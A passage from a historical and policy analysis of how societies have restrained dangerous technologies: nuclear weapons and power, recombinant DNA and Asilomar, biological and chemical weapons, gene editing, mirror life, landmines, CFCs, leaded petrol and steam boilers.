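The NPT still binds its members after a failed conference, and it survived earlier failures in 2015 and 2022. Events in Iran may do more damage. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and, with Israel, began a war in February 2026 that Trump said was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The attacks may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but inspectors can no longer check what is at those sites. Other governments may also conclude that accepting inspections does not protect a country from attack.

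Countries mostly follow the ban on nuclear testing, although it has never become law. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that countries have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Only North Korea has tested in this century. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has 179 parties, but it can take effect only when 44 specific countries have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

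That restraint is now in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered the US military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the order was ambiguous, because it could have meant testing missiles, and the military does not test warheads. Russia's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that Russia still observed its moratorium but would respond to a real American test (Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026)). A week later the United States set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, said the explosion would help detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects it with allegations that China is testing in secret, which China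 denies. Better detection would strengthen restraint, since countries can trust a moratorium more if they can detect violations.

### Nuclear power, where control may have gone too far

Nuclear power raises the opposite worry, that fear led societies to restrict a useful technology too much. The website Our World in Data compares the deaths that different sources of electricity cause through accidents and air pollution. For each terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, its estimates are:

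| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Running a town of 150,000 people entirely on coal would be expected to cause about 25 deaths a year, compared with about one every 33 years for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. It depends on how many later cancer deaths are attributed to Chernobyl, but a high estimate of 16,000 would raise it only to about 0.2 deaths a year, less than a hundredth of the figure for coal.

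Many countries have nevertheless limited nuclear power, as Slovic's work on dread would predict. Italy has banned it. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises research by Jeffrey Heninger on nuclear power as a case of restraint. Korzekwa estimates that such limits sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths a year, and says that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

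New technologies usually become cheaper by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, three doublings would cut it by about half. Nuclear plants in the United States and France followed this pattern until about 1970, when their costs began to rise. Korzekwa argues that regulation and public opposition raised the price of each plant, so companies built fewer and learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

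The rival explanation is that nuclear power was a bad investment. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. Costs also rose, though much more gradually, in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 paper in *Joule* that most of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules account for some of that extra work, but so do poor planning and the practice of designing each plant almost from scratch.

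The two explanations overlap, because fear can stop a technology by making it expensive. The difference between France and the United States suggests that regulation and opposition mattered a good deal, but costs rose in France too, so they were probably not the only cause of the tenfold increase. Korzekwa also questions how strong the temptation to build nuclear plants was. Much of the benefit of replacing coal is cleaner air for everyone, which power companies can't charge for. A company that declines to build an unprofitable plant is not showing restraint, even if the plant would benefit society.

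Some of this restraint is now weakening. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, but in October 2026 the US energy secretary said it would be running again before the end of the year (The National, *Palisades nuclear plant will restart before end of year, Chris Wright says*, 2026). Demand for electricity from data centres is one reason for the revival. An opponent accused the owners of playing "radioactive Russian roulette". The metaphor implies a risk of about one in six each time, far above anything in the record of nuclear power, but the objections to this plant are more specific. A fuel assembly tipped over there in September, without releasing radiation, and regulators found that employees in two departments were reluctant to raise safety concerns.

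### Which kinds of control worked

| Kind of control | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds it | Failed in the 1940s, but many capable countries later held back | Strong in some countries, such as Italy; no worldwide limit |
| Who gets it | Largely successful: ten countries in eight decades | Wide access, with inspections |
| How people use it, and what harm it does | No use in war since 1945, but harm from testing and a continuing risk of accidents | Few deaths for the electricity produced |
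| Whether anyone can withdraw it | Partly: South Africa's arsenal and most Cold War warheads, but not the knowledge | Yes, country by country, though some plants reopen |

The third row looks worse to people who lived downwind of a nuclear test. The Korea Times quotes Tina Cordova, whose family lived near the site of the first test, in New Mexico in 1945. Nobody warned them before or after, and she told the UN that every generation of her family since then had suffered from cancer. One family's illnesses cannot prove their cause, but governments exposed many communities to fallout without asking them.

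Control over access has been the greatest success, and much of that success comes from the physical materials a bomb requires. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain an explosion, and a typical uranium bomb needs about 90%. Plutonium, the alternative, is made in reactors. Either way, a country needs large, expensive plants and rare materials that others can count, seal or refuse to sell. Vermeer finds that physical things are generally much easier to control than information. The nuclear record fits this finding, since secrecy failed within four years while control of materials has worked fairly well for decades.

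The small number of actors helped too. No private company or terrorist group has built a bomb, so diplomats have had to deal only with governments, which have allies, trade and reputations to lose. Warheads also have no civilian market, so a country that gave them up did not have to close an industry.

None of this made control automatic. The peaceful and military uses of uranium share most of their equipment, and Röhrlich points out that most crises over proliferation have been disputes about where to draw the line between the two uses. Enrichment plants have also become easier to hide. K-25, which the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the 1940s, was among the largest buildings in the world, whereas Iran's plant at Fordow, which uses modern centrifuges, fits inside a mountain. Western intelligence agencies still discovered Fordow before it opened.

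## The record of control over biological research and biological weapons

Biology has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium and large plants that a nuclear bomb requires. The experiments that worried molecular biologists in the early 1970s needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, and much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Scientists nevertheless paused some of this research, and governments agreed to ban biological weapons. The scientists appear to have observed the pause, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on an enormous scale.

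### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial DNA. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the combined DNA might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the former director of the US National Institutes of Health. The comparison implied that there was still time to prevent a disaster. Berg postponed the riskiest part of the work.

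By 1973 new tools had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Berg and six other scientists met in April 1974, and in July they published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA.

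The pause lasted about seven months. It counts as restraint because the scientists badly wanted to do the work. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same. But the pause was voluntary and had no inspectors, so we can say only that no breach came to light.

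### Graded rules at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the paused recombinant DNA experiments. On the third evening, lawyers explained how the courts might hold them liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they agreed by a large majority that the work should go on with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause.

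The statement, published as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Each level added to the one before it:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth; access for laboratory staff only |
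| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, and organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and organisms that rigorous tests have shown to be confined to the laboratory |

Even the second level changed how biologists worked, because at the time they often drew up cultures by mouth with only a cotton plug for protection. The newest idea was to use weakened organisms, which would probably die if they escaped, so that safety did not depend entirely on doors and gloves. For some experiments, the NIH later required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the lab. The scientists also put off a few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

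Berg and colleagues wrote that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as people learned more. This is a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma, in which people know too little about a technology while it is still easy to change. Overly strict rules waste time and money, but officials can loosen them, whereas an escaped organism might be impossible to recall.

The NIH turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in June 1976. They bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The NIH first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978. By then, scientists thought it very unlikely that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could become dangerous. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments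 with that strain, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted those experiments. In April 1981, two scientists had proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. If 100 million experiments had each carried a 3 in 100 million risk of harm, the chance of seeing no harm would have been about 5%, so the average risk was probably lower. But most of these experiments were routine and followed safety rules, so their safety record does not show that the experiments postponed in 1975 would have been equally safe.

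### Praise and criticism fifty years later

Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, says that the safety rules are still in force in the United States and have greatly influenced other countries' rules. Berg thought the main achievement was public trust, earned because the people who raised the alarm had the most to gain from continuing the research.

The public had little part in the meeting. Berg chose the guests, and the sixteen journalists who attended had to agree not to publish anything until it was over. The group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the attendees never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke at the meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that although worries about danger had prompted it, most of the scientists were excited about getting on with the research.

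The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, described three competing accounts of the 1975 meeting: a model of ethical self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to avoid outside regulation (Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025). Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, made a version of the third criticism when she told the BBC that scientists who show they are responsible are also suggesting that they don't need outsiders to control them (Ford School, *Scientists meet for the 50 year anniversary of genetic science conference*, 2025). Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) similarly describes the scientists as publicly announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it on them.

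Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation may win public acceptance in the short run but has ultimately created distrust. That may be so, but later disputes, such as those over genetically modified food, also had other causes, and it is hard to tell how much Asilomar contributed.

Asilomar was only the first stage of control, and outsiders gained a say after the conference. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a public hearing on the research. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that in February 1977 the city passed an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines, with regular inspections of laboratories.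 Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so local regulation did not ruin the field there. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

The conference also left out deliberate misuse. Berg later replied to this criticism, and to complaints that the conference had ignored ethics, by saying that such problems were still far in the future. This defence is reasonable for gene therapy but poor for biological weapons, because the Soviet Union had already decided to use the new techniques to make them.

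### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones, so it gave up fairly little.

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for on-site checks and a ban on research. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. The final text, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons, but leaves each country to monitor its own compliance.

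At the end of 1971, as diplomats were finishing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. NDU Press (2016) reports that the expansion aimed to use genetic engineering to make microbes better suited to war. According to Johnson, the NIH's advisory committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons in June 1982, but decided that the convention already covered it. That reading was correct, but the Soviet Union was violating the convention at the time.

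In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries had no right to send inspectors. The treaty lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, says that countries have used this procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia made a debunked accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

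The programme became known largely through defectors. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and ordered it to stop, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Senior Russian officials later denied it again, according to NDU Press, and outsiders cannot check whether all of the work ended.

This fits the competition game described earlier, in which an agreement holds only if inspectors are likely to catch a cheat in time. Mistrust made things worse. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they would have been harder than nuclear inspections because a biological plant has no equivalent of enriched uranium to count, and its operators can destroy their cultures and restart production later.

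The ban still made the Soviet programme a breach of law that the government had to hide, which gave the United States and Britain grounds to demand its closure once they knew about it. Apart from the Soviet Union, Iraq is the best-documented violator. As with nuclear weapons, many of the countries that complied probably never wanted biological weapons. The treaty is aimed at governments, but individuals can also do harm. In 2001, five people died after someone sent anthrax spores through the post in the United States. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

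Countries are still negotiating over how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A working group set up in 2022, whose topics include compliance and verification, failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). At its next-to-last session, in August 2026, the group adopted only a short procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). SIPRI describes the norm against biological weapons as strong but says countries have found it difficult to build effective institutions around it.

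### Editing inherited genes

A child who develops from a gene-edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations, whereas a change to the genes of an adult's blood cells ends with that patient. By 2013, researchers had adapted CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, for use in human cells, which made editing embryos practical. Scientists soon called for a pause on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted them.

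In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The work broke Chinese regulations, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer counts the case as a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the experiment and did not stop it. The punishment may have deterred others, but it could not reverse the changes to the children's genes.

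Some scientists then called for a global moratorium, while others thought it unnecessary and unhelpful. Vermeer notes that major reports in 2020 and 2021 set out conditions for any future use instead of strictly recommending a moratorium. Berg had predicted this kind of difficulty in 2004. He thought the Asilomar approach worked because the question was new, the concern was safety and opponents had not yet organised. Inherited gene editing also raises disputes about money, religion and what parents may choose for their children, which laboratory precautions cannot settle.

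The language had changed too. *CRISPR as agent*, a study of scientific texts, finds that the Asilomar statement repeatedly describes scientists as constructing and creating things, which presents them as able to restrain what they make. In later writing, it finds, CRISPR itself seems to be the actor, and it argues that such metaphors make responsible research harder. A study of texts cannot show that the change in wording affected what anyone did. He Jiankui may have gone ahead for reasons unrelated to language, such as ambition.

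In May 2025 three professional organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. But that year Manhattan Genomics, a US start-up, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that another start-up, Preventive, had raised $30 million and was looking for places where embryo editing is allowed, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed the method was safe. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start pregnancies with edited embryos.

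A national rule of this kind can fail if patients are willing to travel. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, which uses a donor's egg to replace a small part of the mother's inherited DNA. Clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it, according to an investigation by the news site STAT. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of inherited gene editing, reported on the investigation in November 2026. Other countries may also change their rules. The same month, Wits University in Johannesburg described a national dialogue on whether, and for what purposes, South Africa should allow inherited editing.

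### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror organism, which would be built from the opposite forms, was still hypothetical in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might be exceptionally dangerous to people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders not pay for such work. They thought the technology was probably at least a decade away.

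The warning was stricter than the 1974 letter because the mirror-life scientists asked for a halt with no planned end. They also acted at a much earlier stage, before anyone had the technology, whereas Berg and colleagues paused experiments that laboratories could already do. In Salon's cable car metaphor, the brakes are still on. Some of the signatories, including the biologist Kate Adamala, were giving up their own hopes of making mirror cells.

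Most of the later debate has been about where research should stop. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Few people want to ban these, but some of the same work could help someone make a whole mirror organism. A limit set too early would block useful medicine, but if it is set too late, little work would remain before someone could make the organism. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where to set the limit. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, though its recommendations do not bind governments.

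The agreement so far is encouraging but has not been seriously tested, because few people lose much by giving up something they cannot yet make. It will be stronger evidence if it still holds when a laboratory could be within a year or two of making it.

### Whether small communities explain the successes

| Kind of control | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Inherited gene editing | Mirror life |
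|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds it | Succeeded for seven months, and longer for the riskiest work | Failed in the Soviet Union and Iraq | Mostly successful, with one proven breach | Successful so far, but hardly tested |
| Who gets it | Wide access under safety rules | Partial; the equipment has peaceful uses | Strong in some countries, weak across borders | No binding worldwide limit |
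| How people use it, and what harm it does | Very good record | Little use in war since 1945, but deaths at Sverdlovsk and in the United States | Long-term effects on the children unknown | Not yet applicable |
| Whether anyone can withdraw it | Nobody tried after the pause | Stocks yes, knowledge no | Clinics can stop, but the edits remain | Prevention is the aim, because recall might be impossible |

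Asilomar and mirror biology might suggest that small groups of professionals can control what larger societies cannot. According to Clark, only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the research discussed at Asilomar in 1975. Their leaders knew one another and could fit into one conference hall. Mirror biology is also a small field, and the people best placed to build a mirror organism were among those who asked for a halt.

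But small communities also break promises. In the early 1970s the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis would share certain hybrid viruses only with scientists who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that several signers broke it. Watson had also threatened to force Lewis to hand over the viruses. He Jiankui's colleagues kept quiet about his experiment, and thousands of trained scientists in the Soviet programme kept a much larger secret.

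Money probably mattered as much as size. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could punish a laboratory by withdrawing its funding, as the National Library of Medicine points out. The scientists also expected to resume work within months, under rules they had helped to write. Soviet weapons scientists answered to a government that wanted the weapons, and colleagues abroad who disapproved could not cut off their funding. A gene-editing company with private investors and a clinic overseas would be similarly hard for other scientists to stop.

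## The record of control over chemicals, landmines, boilers and aircraft

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did so before their experiments had hurt anyone. With most dangerous technologies, people have waited for injuries and deaths and then argued for years about the cause. Chemical weapons, landmines, ozone-depleting chemicals, leaded petrol, steam boilers and aircraft all did harm before anyone controlled them well. The delays ranged from about a decade to about a century, and some of the controls are now weakening.

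### Chemical weapons

In 1899, before any army had used poison gas on a large scale, many governments agreed not to fire projectiles designed to spread it. On 22 April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine toward the Allied lines near Ypres in Belgium (EUISS, *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*). The attack got round the wording of the ban because the gas came from cylinders in the trenches, not projectiles (Nonproliferation E-Learning, *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*). Both sides then used gas, and it killed nearly 100,000 people during the First World War (UNODA, *Chemical Weapons*).

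A broader ban followed in 1925, ten years after Ypres. The Geneva Protocol forbids the use of chemical weapons in war, but it lets countries make and store them, and many signatories reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and by the 1970s and 1980s about 25 countries were developing chemical weapons. In 1988 Iraq killed more than 5,000 civilians with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Given this record, Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) is too generous in treating the protocol as a quick success because it came only twelve years after a laboratory accident in Berlin revealed what mustard gas does to skin.

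The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site that another member has not declared, though no member has ever done so. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors.

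OPCW inspectors have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, which was American, on 7 July 2023, 108 years after the gas attack at Ypres (OPCW, 2023).

Inspectors can miss weapons that a state does not declare, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid airstrikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspections in 2013 and 2014 removed a large arsenal, but Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria listed 26 locations, while the OPCW suspects about 100 more. In May 2026, after Assad's government had fallen, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that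 they have since verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, but that 19 of their 26 questions about Syria's declaration remain open.

Russia's war in Ukraine has weakened the ban further. Ukraine (2026) counts more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used hazardous chemical munitions, and independent laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples from the battlefield. The convention allows police to use CS but forbids armies to use it as a weapon. The laboratory results do not establish who released the gas. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called on the OPCW to identify those responsible and said that the norm against chemical weapons is under more pressure than at any time since countries signed the convention.

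### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine can kill or maim someone decades after soldiers lay it. A 1980 agreement restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. In October 1992, six organisations that had seen the effects of mines in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. Its members must stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

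The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectors of its own. Researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines collect public information and publish their findings every year. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that treaty members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from 8,807 in 1999 (Article 36, *Fifteen years after the landmine ban the number of new casualties halves*, 2012) to 3,308 in 2013. Landmine Monitor (2014) argues that the real fall was even larger, because recording had improved. It also reports that the number of countries producing mines had dropped from more than 50 to 11. The landmine ban treaty was probably not the only cause, since several heavily mined countries, such as Angola and Cambodia, also became more peaceful.

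The trend then reversed. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) gives 7,093 casualties for 2020 and about 4,700 for 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), there were 6,929 in 2025, and half of the civilian casualties were children, who often mistake mines for toys.

These figures are weaker evidence about the treaty than they seem. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined it. Syria's total rose by 587 in a year, while the worldwide total rose by 650. Many of the Syrian victims were refugees returning to land already full of explosives, so the increase comes mostly from old mines, not from members violating the treaty.

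The withdrawals are better evidence that control can be undone. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Ukraine has announced that it is suspending its participation, which the treaty does not allow, and has used and produced mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines and that Finland will start producing a million in 2028. Poland's planned purchase is about 130 times the 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

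It is debatable whether these countries needed the mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said that other weapons were far more efficient. Estonia's commander said much the same that December. The governments answer that the danger has grown and that their armies should be free to choose. The treaty may also have encouraged them to leave while still at peace, because a member at war cannot withdraw until the war ends.

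### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer replacement. By the 1970s manufacturers were also using CFCs in foam and spray cans.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it in another reaction, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would have been a disaster.

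Nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC spray cans within a few years, but manufacturers called the theory unproven and other uses of CFCs grew. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning and just before research flights through the ozone hole provided the clearest evidence that chlorine was responsible.

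The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. But its members meet regularly to consider new science, and by 1992 they had agreed to phase them out completely by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and could draw on a fund to pay for new equipment.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty to profit. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country outside the treaty would lose most of its market. This lowered the payoff, in the competition game, for building while others held back. Substitutes also helped. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

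Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. A 2009 study led by NASA scientists simulated a world without these controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

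Control has lasted, with one serious breach. Emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, started rising after 2012, although no country reported making any. Scientists noticed the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell again by 2019. Large-scale production is hard to hide because the atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to cut those too.

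### Leaded petrol

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. General Motors and its partners began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

In October 1924, soon after leaded petrol was introduced, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making the lead additive, some after violent hallucinations. The following year Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease at Harvard, argued that leaded petrol would endanger the public as well. The companies replied that the deaths were a factory safety problem, that nobody had proved any harm from exhaust, and that engines needed the additive.

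Changing Lanes recounts that Midgley had already shown that ethanol also prevented knocking, and says General Motors suppressed this solution because it could not patent ethanol. Patents surely mattered, but lead was also much cheaper to use. A gallon of petrol needed less than a teaspoon of the lead compound, whereas ethanol had to make up a large part of the fuel.

In 1926 a US government committee found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline and recommended more research. The industry paid for nearly all of that research over the next forty years. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, said that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused what was typical with what was natural, and that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

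American refiners began selling unleaded petrol widely in the 1970s, partly because new cars needed catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins the converters. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. This was strong evidence against the industry's claim that exhaust did no harm, and the government then sharply tightened its limits on lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

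No country seems likely to bring back leaded petrol, because modern cars cannot use it and nobody profits from selling it to drivers. But many small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and lead from cars remains in the soil of many cities.

### Steam boilers

A boiler holds water well above its normal boiling point, and only pressure keeps the water liquid. If the metal tears, much of the water turns to steam at once and expands violently. Steamboats spread quickly on American rivers after 1807, many of them with high-pressure boilers. One of the first bad explosions came in 1816, and by 1848 about 230 explosions had killed more than 2,500 people.

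For years engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that hot iron split water into explosive gases. In 1830 the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, an early case of federal research funding. The institute's experiments ruled out the gas theory and found that excess pressure and weak metal were enough to explain the explosions.

Congress passed a law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but did not specify how to test a boiler or what an inspector had to know, and the explosions continued. A much stronger law followed in 1852, 36 years after the explosion of 1816. It limited the working pressure, required engineers to have licences and made inspectors test each boiler by pumping in cold water to above its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak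 boiler would leak or crack during the test without exploding.

Fewer passengers died after 1852, but the law worked only when people obeyed it. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi while running on a hastily patched boiler and carrying several times its legal number of passengers. More than 1,100 people died, most of them Union soldiers going home from prison camps.

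The federal law did not cover factories, where insurers took the lead. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so it inspected boilers before insuring them and could refuse dangerous ones. Owners without insurance escaped these checks. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote detailed rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a national code, its first edition dated 1914, and states gradually made it compulsory. Manufacturers also had reason to want the code, because they could sell the same boiler in every state that adopted it.

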